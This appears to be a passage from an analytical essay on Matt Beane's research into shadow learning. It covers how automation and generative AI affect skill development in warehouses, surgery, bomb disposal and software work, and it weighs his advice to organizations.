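The obstacles Beane saw in hospitals therefore seem to be more widespread than the rule breaking. The bank separated beginners from difficult work, the start-up separated managers from customers, and the edX professors had to learn two methods at once. But only the bankers responded much as his theory would predict, by going against an established or emerging rule to gain a skill, and even they had the support of senior people.

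### Warehouse workers and the time to learn

For his next project, Beane collected his own evidence in warehouses. The chief executive of a robotics start-up had asked him and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, now at Stanford, how the company's machines were affecting workers. Beane replied that a study of one company would mostly find failure and despair, but he thought a study of several might find the rare places where things had gone well. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Age of Automation*, eight firms selling AI-enabled robots for picking and packing had joined by early 2021 and given the researchers detailed access under a nondisclosure agreement.

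The researchers planned three phases. In the first, a team would use hundreds of interviews, productivity data and dozens of multi-day visits to compare warehouses over time and find out when organizations and frontline workers adapt well to the robots. In the second, the researchers hoped to test their hypotheses by adding questions to the US Census Bureau's business surveys, one of which goes to 50,000 or 60,000 firms every two years. The third would be a randomized trial, if they could persuade companies to take part. This design was more ambitious than that of the surgical study, which also looked for rare successes but had no later stage to test their causes. In early 2021 the project was still in its first phase.

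Describing early findings to Axios for *How the automation economy can turn human workers into robots* (2021), Beane said warehouses had engineered the work to need as little human skill as possible. Many workers were in isolated places, worked long shifts and couldn't unionize effectively, which left them "no energy or time to learn the new skills" that might keep them ahead of automation. He said he would struggle to name an industry in history whose jobs required so little of people.

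This is a problem for shadow learning as a general account of how people respond to intelligent machines. A resident who wanted to practice could stay late at the simulator or look for an attending who would let her operate. If Beane's description is right, a warehouse worker has far fewer such opportunities. Strain theory predicts that people will try to find another way to learn, but doing so takes time and some freedom of movement. The theory also assumes there is a skill worth pursuing, and the machine may have removed most of the skill from warehouse work.

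Beane later made similar comments in Retail Brew's *AI-powered automation is helping retailers keep up with demand*. In that article, the director of a warehouse in Louisville, Kentucky, said pickers there had become "bot tenders" with more technical jobs, and the founder of a Norwegian beard-care company said most of his former warehouse workers now worked in the office. Beane thought such moves to the office were unlikely to be the norm, and his fieldwork indicated that promotion to bot tender made work less engaging.

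A survey of a different company, reported in Kowalski's *Unfulfilled* (2025), gives some idea of the size of the effect. It compared 1,506 hourly workers in 16 warehouses belonging to one American retailer. Some warehouses used collaborative robots, which share the floor with workers and bring or carry goods for them. Others used conveyor belts or hand-pulled carts. Kowalski measured skill discretion by asking whether the job was varied and required workers to learn new things.

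Workers in the robot warehouses scored 0.059 lower on skill discretion than those in the cart warehouses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after adjustment for pay, tenure, department and several other factors. That is about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. They also reported less say over their work and less support from coworkers. Workers in the conveyor warehouses scored about the same as those in the robot warehouses, so the robots seem to be no worse for learning than an older kind of automation.

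The difference is modest, and the average answer in the robot warehouses was still 3.7 out of 5, above neutral. This is hard to reconcile with Beane's harsher description, although he visited other companies. The results are correlational, and the retailer's managers chose which warehouses got robots. Kowalski found little sign that they had chosen sites where jobs were already worse.

The training times may be more revealing than the scores. An employee of Sigma, Kowalski's name for the retailer, said that pickers could start working with the robots after an hour of instruction, whereas the older methods took several weeks. Cart workers have to know where things are in a very large building, but pickers who work with the robots don't. A worker who can learn the approved job in an hour has no need to break rules to learn it. The skills that might lead to a better job, such as maintaining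 the robots, are used elsewhere in the building.

None of these accounts of warehouse work describes anyone breaking a rule to learn. The closest case is in Kowalski's cart warehouses, where workers find ways to chat on the floor although managers discourage it. Some of that talk may well pass on useful knowledge, but Kowalski doesn't report that it does. With the robots, workers have fewer chances to chat because they have to stay in areas that their colleagues can't enter.

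## What organizations get wrong and what managers should do, 2019 to 2026

In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, Beane says managers' decisions create a "novice optional" situation, in which a machine lets the expert work without the beginner. In a talk covered by MIT Sloan's *The War Between Technological Productivity and Human Skill*, he said that if you ask an expert when to bring in a beginner, "the practical answer is likely never". He doesn't suggest that managers intend to stop people from learning.

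Each of these decisions can be reasonable. In *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology*, Beane grants that a slower operation means more time under anesthesia, which can cause strokes. But the harm from not training people comes later. In her first job as an independent surgeon, Kristen takes seven hours to do a robotic operation that should have taken three, and her patient loses about ten times as much blood as her mentor's patient would have. By then she may well be working for a different hospital from the one that saved time by not training her. Beane warns organizations that they are hollowing themselves out, but if an employer's trainees leave, much of the harm can fall on others.

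Senior people can also misjudge how a skill develops. According to UC Santa Barbara, one mentor dismissed the hours that successful residents spent on surgical videos, telling Beane that "watching movies doesn't make you an actor". In Beane's article, a chief of surgery makes nearly the same remark about surgeons who had only watched robotic operations and couldn't perform them. The criticism is fair in their case, but it is a poor reason to discourage video study among residents who had almost no other way to practice.

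Middle managers help keep the problem hidden. Beane writes that they often ignore shadow learning because it gets results, as long as nobody openly acknowledges it. Senior managers then see some trainees becoming skilled and have no reason to doubt the official training. The learner carries the risk, because a resident who admitted to seeking out the least skilled attendings could lose status or practice time, while the manager who ignored it could claim not to have known.

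### The advice of 2019

Beane drew a tactic from each of the four responses he had identified. Learners should get chances to struggle near the limit of their ability in real work, not simulations, so that they can make mistakes and recover. The best frontline workers should have a recognized way to coach others. Managers should change roles and incentives to help people master the new methods. Organizations should build "skill repositories", searchable collections of tools and annotated expert guidance that learners can use and add to.

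Beane also proposed three broader strategies. The first is to keep studying shadow learning, because it changes as the machines change. Employees are unlikely to tell a senior manager which rules they are breaking, so he recommends a neutral third party who guarantees strict anonymity and compares practices across many workplaces. The people he studied spoke openly partly because they knew he was observing many groups, which made it harder to trace anything to them.

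Organizations should then adapt what they find when designing work and technology. For the Los Angeles police, Beane suggested a better PredPol interface, new roles linking officers with software engineers, and a collection of good examples chosen by officers.

Beane's remaining strategy is to use intelligent machines to coach learners, coach experts on their mentoring and connect the two groups. As a doctoral student at MIT, Juho Kim built tools that let viewers annotate instructional videos and offered explanations and practice where many earlier viewers had paused. Beane also imagined a system that would show an apprentice welder the best welder's technique, record the apprentice's attempt and connect the two welders when necessary.

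Beane warns that it is "almost always a bad idea" to copy deviant practices uncritically. They can do harm, and some could only work for a few people. If every resident looked for the weakest attendings, those attendings' patients would routinely have an inexperienced surgeon and a supervisor who couldn't spot the errors.

### From undersupervised struggle to graded independence

Undersupervised struggle shows how a manager might adapt a practice without copying it. According to Admired Leadership's *The Skill Code* (2024), a summary of Beane's book with page references, Beane considered it central that the resident was working near the limit of their ability and that an attending was always available to help. A hospital can keep both features and drop the secrecy. It could rank the steps of an operation by difficulty and let residents earn each step by showing they can do the one before.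 The attending would stay within reach and agree beforehand on what would justify taking back the controls, so that a resident could recover from a small error. The hospital would also record complications and operating times.

Something similar has worked outside robotic surgery. The American College of Surgeons (2018) describes a clinic in which third-year residents assessed patients and performed minor procedures independently. Complication rates were similar to those in clinics run by attendings, and the residents liked the independence. Minor office procedures leave far more room for error than robotic dissection, so a hospital can't use this result to decide how much of a robotic operation to hand over. But it suggests residents can work independently without extra harm when the work suits their ability.

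### Challenge, complexity and connection

Beane's 2024 book, *The Skill Code*, describes the conditions that skill requires. He told McKinsey that, across more than 30 occupations and types of technology, people who built skill unusually fast were protecting the same three things: challenge, complexity and connection. Challenge means working close to the limit of one's ability. Complexity means understanding the wider system around one's own task. MIT Sloan gives the example of a production-line worker who watches how colleagues pack and ship the part she makes and later has useful ideas when the line breaks down. Connection means bonds of trust and respect between expert and novice.

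Connection adds the expert's trust to the earlier explanation, which was mostly about lost practice time. A beginner who hardly takes part can't ask good questions or show that she is learning. The expert comes to trust her less and gives her fewer chances, so she falls further behind.

Beane wants these conditions to be "healthy", but it can be hard to know in advance what that means. Admired Leadership quotes him as saying that too much challenge leads to burnout and too little to stagnation, but a manager may not find out that the level was wrong until somebody burns out or stagnates. It can be just as hard to tell in advance what meets his definition of productive deviance.

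The book's method has three stages. Managers first discover where the conditions are healthy or under threat in their own workplace, and why. They then develop technology and ways of working that serve both skill and productivity. Finally, they deploy the changes, which Beane regards as the hard part. He avoids a universal recipe because occupations differ so much. That is sensible, but it makes the method hard to test, because one can always blame a failure on poor discovery or deployment.

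### A robot that helped trainees

Bomb disposal is one of the few jobs in which Beane has found that robots improved learning. Before the military had robots, a technician in a 75-pound protective suit walked up to the device alone. The trainee waited in a bombproof truck a hundred meters away and could learn little from the technician's terse radio reports.

The PackBot, a 40-pound robot with one arm, entered service in 2002. In *How can we preserve human ability in the age of machines?*, Beane says that, after some experimentation, an expert and a trainee now sit side by side in the truck. The trainee operates the robot with something like a video game controller, which leaves the expert free to watch the wider scene and ask questions.

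Beane attributes the improvement more to someone's decision to give the trainee the controller than to the robot's design. If the expert had kept the controller, the trainee would have watched from the side, as Kristen did.

This is a good argument against blaming the technology alone, but the surgical robot took trainees away from work they had been doing beside an expert, while the PackBot brought together two people who had been apart. Many of the mistakes a trainee makes in the truck risk damaging a robot, whereas a surgical resident's mistakes risk harming a patient. An attending therefore has a better reason than a bomb technician to keep the controls, and a hospital that decided to share them would also need safeguards.

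### Experts who learn from juniors

A new machine can leave senior people without the expertise their position implies. In *Inverted Apprenticeship*, Beane and Anthony (2024) studied how urological surgeons and investment bankers dealt with this problem. Senior people are busy with difficult cases, are past the usual age for training and are under pressure not to look like learners. Many therefore rearrange their work with juniors to learn the new technology without losing their standing, an arrangement Beane and Anthony call an inverted apprenticeship.

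They found four ways of doing this: seeking, stalling, leveraging and confronting. All four let senior people keep or improve their position, but some taught the seniors much more than others, and most undermined the juniors' learning. According to Admired Leadership, only seeking benefits both groups. Its example is Darren, a senior banker who pulled promising novices away from their usual work early on so that he and they could struggle with the new technology together.

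Inverted apprenticeship therefore mostly describes what experts do, and only one of its four forms is good advice. A manager who simply told senior staff to learn from juniors might end up with any of the four.

Generative AI adds another difficulty, because juniors may not understand it well either. MIT Sloan's *The risk of letting junior professionals teach AI to senior colleagues* covers interviews with 78 junior consultants in July and August 2023, after they had used GPT-4 on a business problem. To deal with inaccurate answers, the consultants tended to suggest changing people's habits, such as by training users to check the results. AI experts would be more likely to choose a system that links to its sources, or to decide where a company can tolerate errors. People have had three more years to learn since then, but the systems have changed too. Darren's approach is less vulnerable to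 this problem, because nobody has to pretend the junior is already an expert.

### Whether a practice survives approval

In *Moving Violations* (2021), Kellogg, Myers and colleagues came close to testing what happens when managers give norm breakers an official role. They spent 20 months at five primary care sites where medical assistants and patient-service representatives were learning new digital tools. The experienced staff didn't know the tools, so managers chose trainers from among the newer employees, partly because the newer employees seemed more willing to depart from tradition.

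At three sites, this set off a competition for status, and the trainees collectively resisted learning. At the other two, managers rotated the trainer's role, and trainees embraced learning because it gave them a way into the higher-status group. The study covered only five sites, and the managers were appointing trainers rather than uncovering shadow learners. Still, it suggests that Beane's advice to use frontline workers as coaches can fail if it makes their colleagues feel demoted.

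Some practices hold up better than others once organizations approve them. Simulator training was just as useful after hospitals began to require it, because it had never depended on anyone's ignorance. Trainees who seek out attendings who can't spot their mistakes are relying on those attendings' ignorance, and no hospital could put that in a curriculum.

Approval also affects who is responsible for harm. Beane discusses the penalties that learners risk, but his 2019 advice doesn't address legal liability. A hospital that designs a program of graded independence takes responsibility for it, which is fairer to residents than letting them break a supervision rule alone. But a hospital that investigates a forbidden practice and finds it dangerous can no longer claim it didn't know, so its lawyers may prefer that it not investigate. The neutral third party could be in an even worse position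 if it promised strict anonymity and then saw a resident injure someone. Any such promise would need an exception for serious harm, which would make some people less candid.

### Concealed use of generative AI

Generative AI has made hidden rule breaking much easier, since workers need only a personal account and a browser. Lichtenberg (2025), in *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming*, reported on an MIT study that found workers using personal chatbot accounts at more than 90 percent of companies. This is a share of companies, not of workers. Most of the workers using these accounts hid it from their IT departments. NTU's *The rise of 'shadow productivity' in the age of AI* (2026) gives typical cases, such as a recruiter who summarizes resumes in minutes and a communications executive who drafts press releases faster.

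Little of this is shadow learning as Beane defines it. The recruiter may be breaking a policy, and a supervisor who likes the speed may be ignoring it, so it could count as productive deviance. But reading only summaries doesn't necessarily make her better at judging candidates. Asking the chatbot to criticize her own assessment of each resume might. Both uses break the same policy, and blocking personal accounts would stop both.

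An experiment with programmers shows how hard it can be to tell the two apart. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 people up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a Python library none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

In Shen and Tamkin's study, the group that used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 than the group without it, and was not significantly faster. (They report a 17 percent gap, but 4.15 points is closer to 15 percent of the total.) The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The group without AI ran into more errors and fixed them unaided, which Shen and Tamkin think is why it learned more. This fits Beane's view that people need to recover from their own mistakes.

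Some participants learned a good deal with AI. Four people who had the assistant write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 percent on the quiz. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they took 24 minutes and scored 86 percent. Seven asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, averaging 22 minutes and 65 percent. A manager who saw only the finished code couldn't have told these people apart. But the groups are tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

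Some participants in the experiment also concealed their use of AI. In the first pilot, 35 percent of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent did so in the second, after stricter warnings. Some also used it on the quiz. They broke the rule to get the work done, and so avoided the part that would have taught them something.

Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They were new to this library but not to programming. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant does.

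Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. An ordinary GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later exam taken without AI by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 percent, with no detectable loss on the exam. In another trial, by Contractor and Reyes, access to an AI assistant improved scores on a later test taken without AI, especially among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts.

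Making people do more of the thinking doesn't always help. In a semester-long trial that Fan also covers, students were more likely to revise their work after direct feedback than after prompts to reflect. Novices often couldn't act on the prompts. Fan concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support any claim about AI's effect on skill across the population.

### Beane's advice on generative AI

Beane doesn't want companies to ban generative AI. In the talk covered by MIT Sloan, he said that a chatbot used in the default way will gradually deprive people of challenge, complexity and connection, and he recommended custom instructions that push the user to learn. The mathematics trial offers some support for this advice, because the better tutor was the same model with different instructions and guardrails.

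He also described undergraduates with little or no coding experience who used AI to analyze a very large dataset in Python. All of them succeeded and felt very capable. Shen and Tamkin's experiment raises the question of how much they could have done without the AI the following week.

MIT Industrial Performance Center's *How can AI lead to better work?* (2026) reports that researchers who spent three years studying more than fifty companies found many using AI to help novices learn faster. In the center's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), the researchers argue that this will require guardrails to steer workers toward learning. They also argue that teamwork may be worth preserving even when one person with AI could do the whole job, partly for the sake of mentoring.

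Beane has become more insistent about human contact between experts and juniors. He said in *The cost of moving fast* (Korte, July 2026) that a senior developer can now do two weeks of work in two hours without needing to approach a junior colleague. He thinks managers should lose part of their bonus if they don't create work that brings experts and juniors together, even when doing so slows things down. His model is the teaching hospital, which accepts a small delay to train a resident.

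That is an odd model for him to choose, since he found that top teaching hospitals failed to train most of their residents on the robot. Attendings kept the controls despite the hospitals' educational mission. A bonus might have stopped them, but a bonus for contact could also lead to many meetings where nobody learns anything. Rewarding what juniors can do unaided afterward would be safer, if companies could measure it.

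Beane says they can't yet. He told Korte that he speaks with the leaders of four to six organizations a week, and that even the best are running their experiments and hiring efforts by hand. He named none that had followed his advice and measured the effect on skill. He also has a commercial interest in the problem, because he and Juho Kim co-founded SkillBench, which sells such measurement. On its *Careers* page, SkillBench lists Microsoft and CommBank as paying customers and promises private coaching for developers and "workforce architecture intelligence" for executives, based on data about how developers use AI tools.

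This is in tension with his 2019 advice. Shadow learners talked to Beane because he was an outsider who protected their identities, whereas SkillBench's customers are the learners' employers. The data could show which uses of AI build skill if developers believe the coaching is private, but otherwise those with something to hide can go back to their personal accounts.
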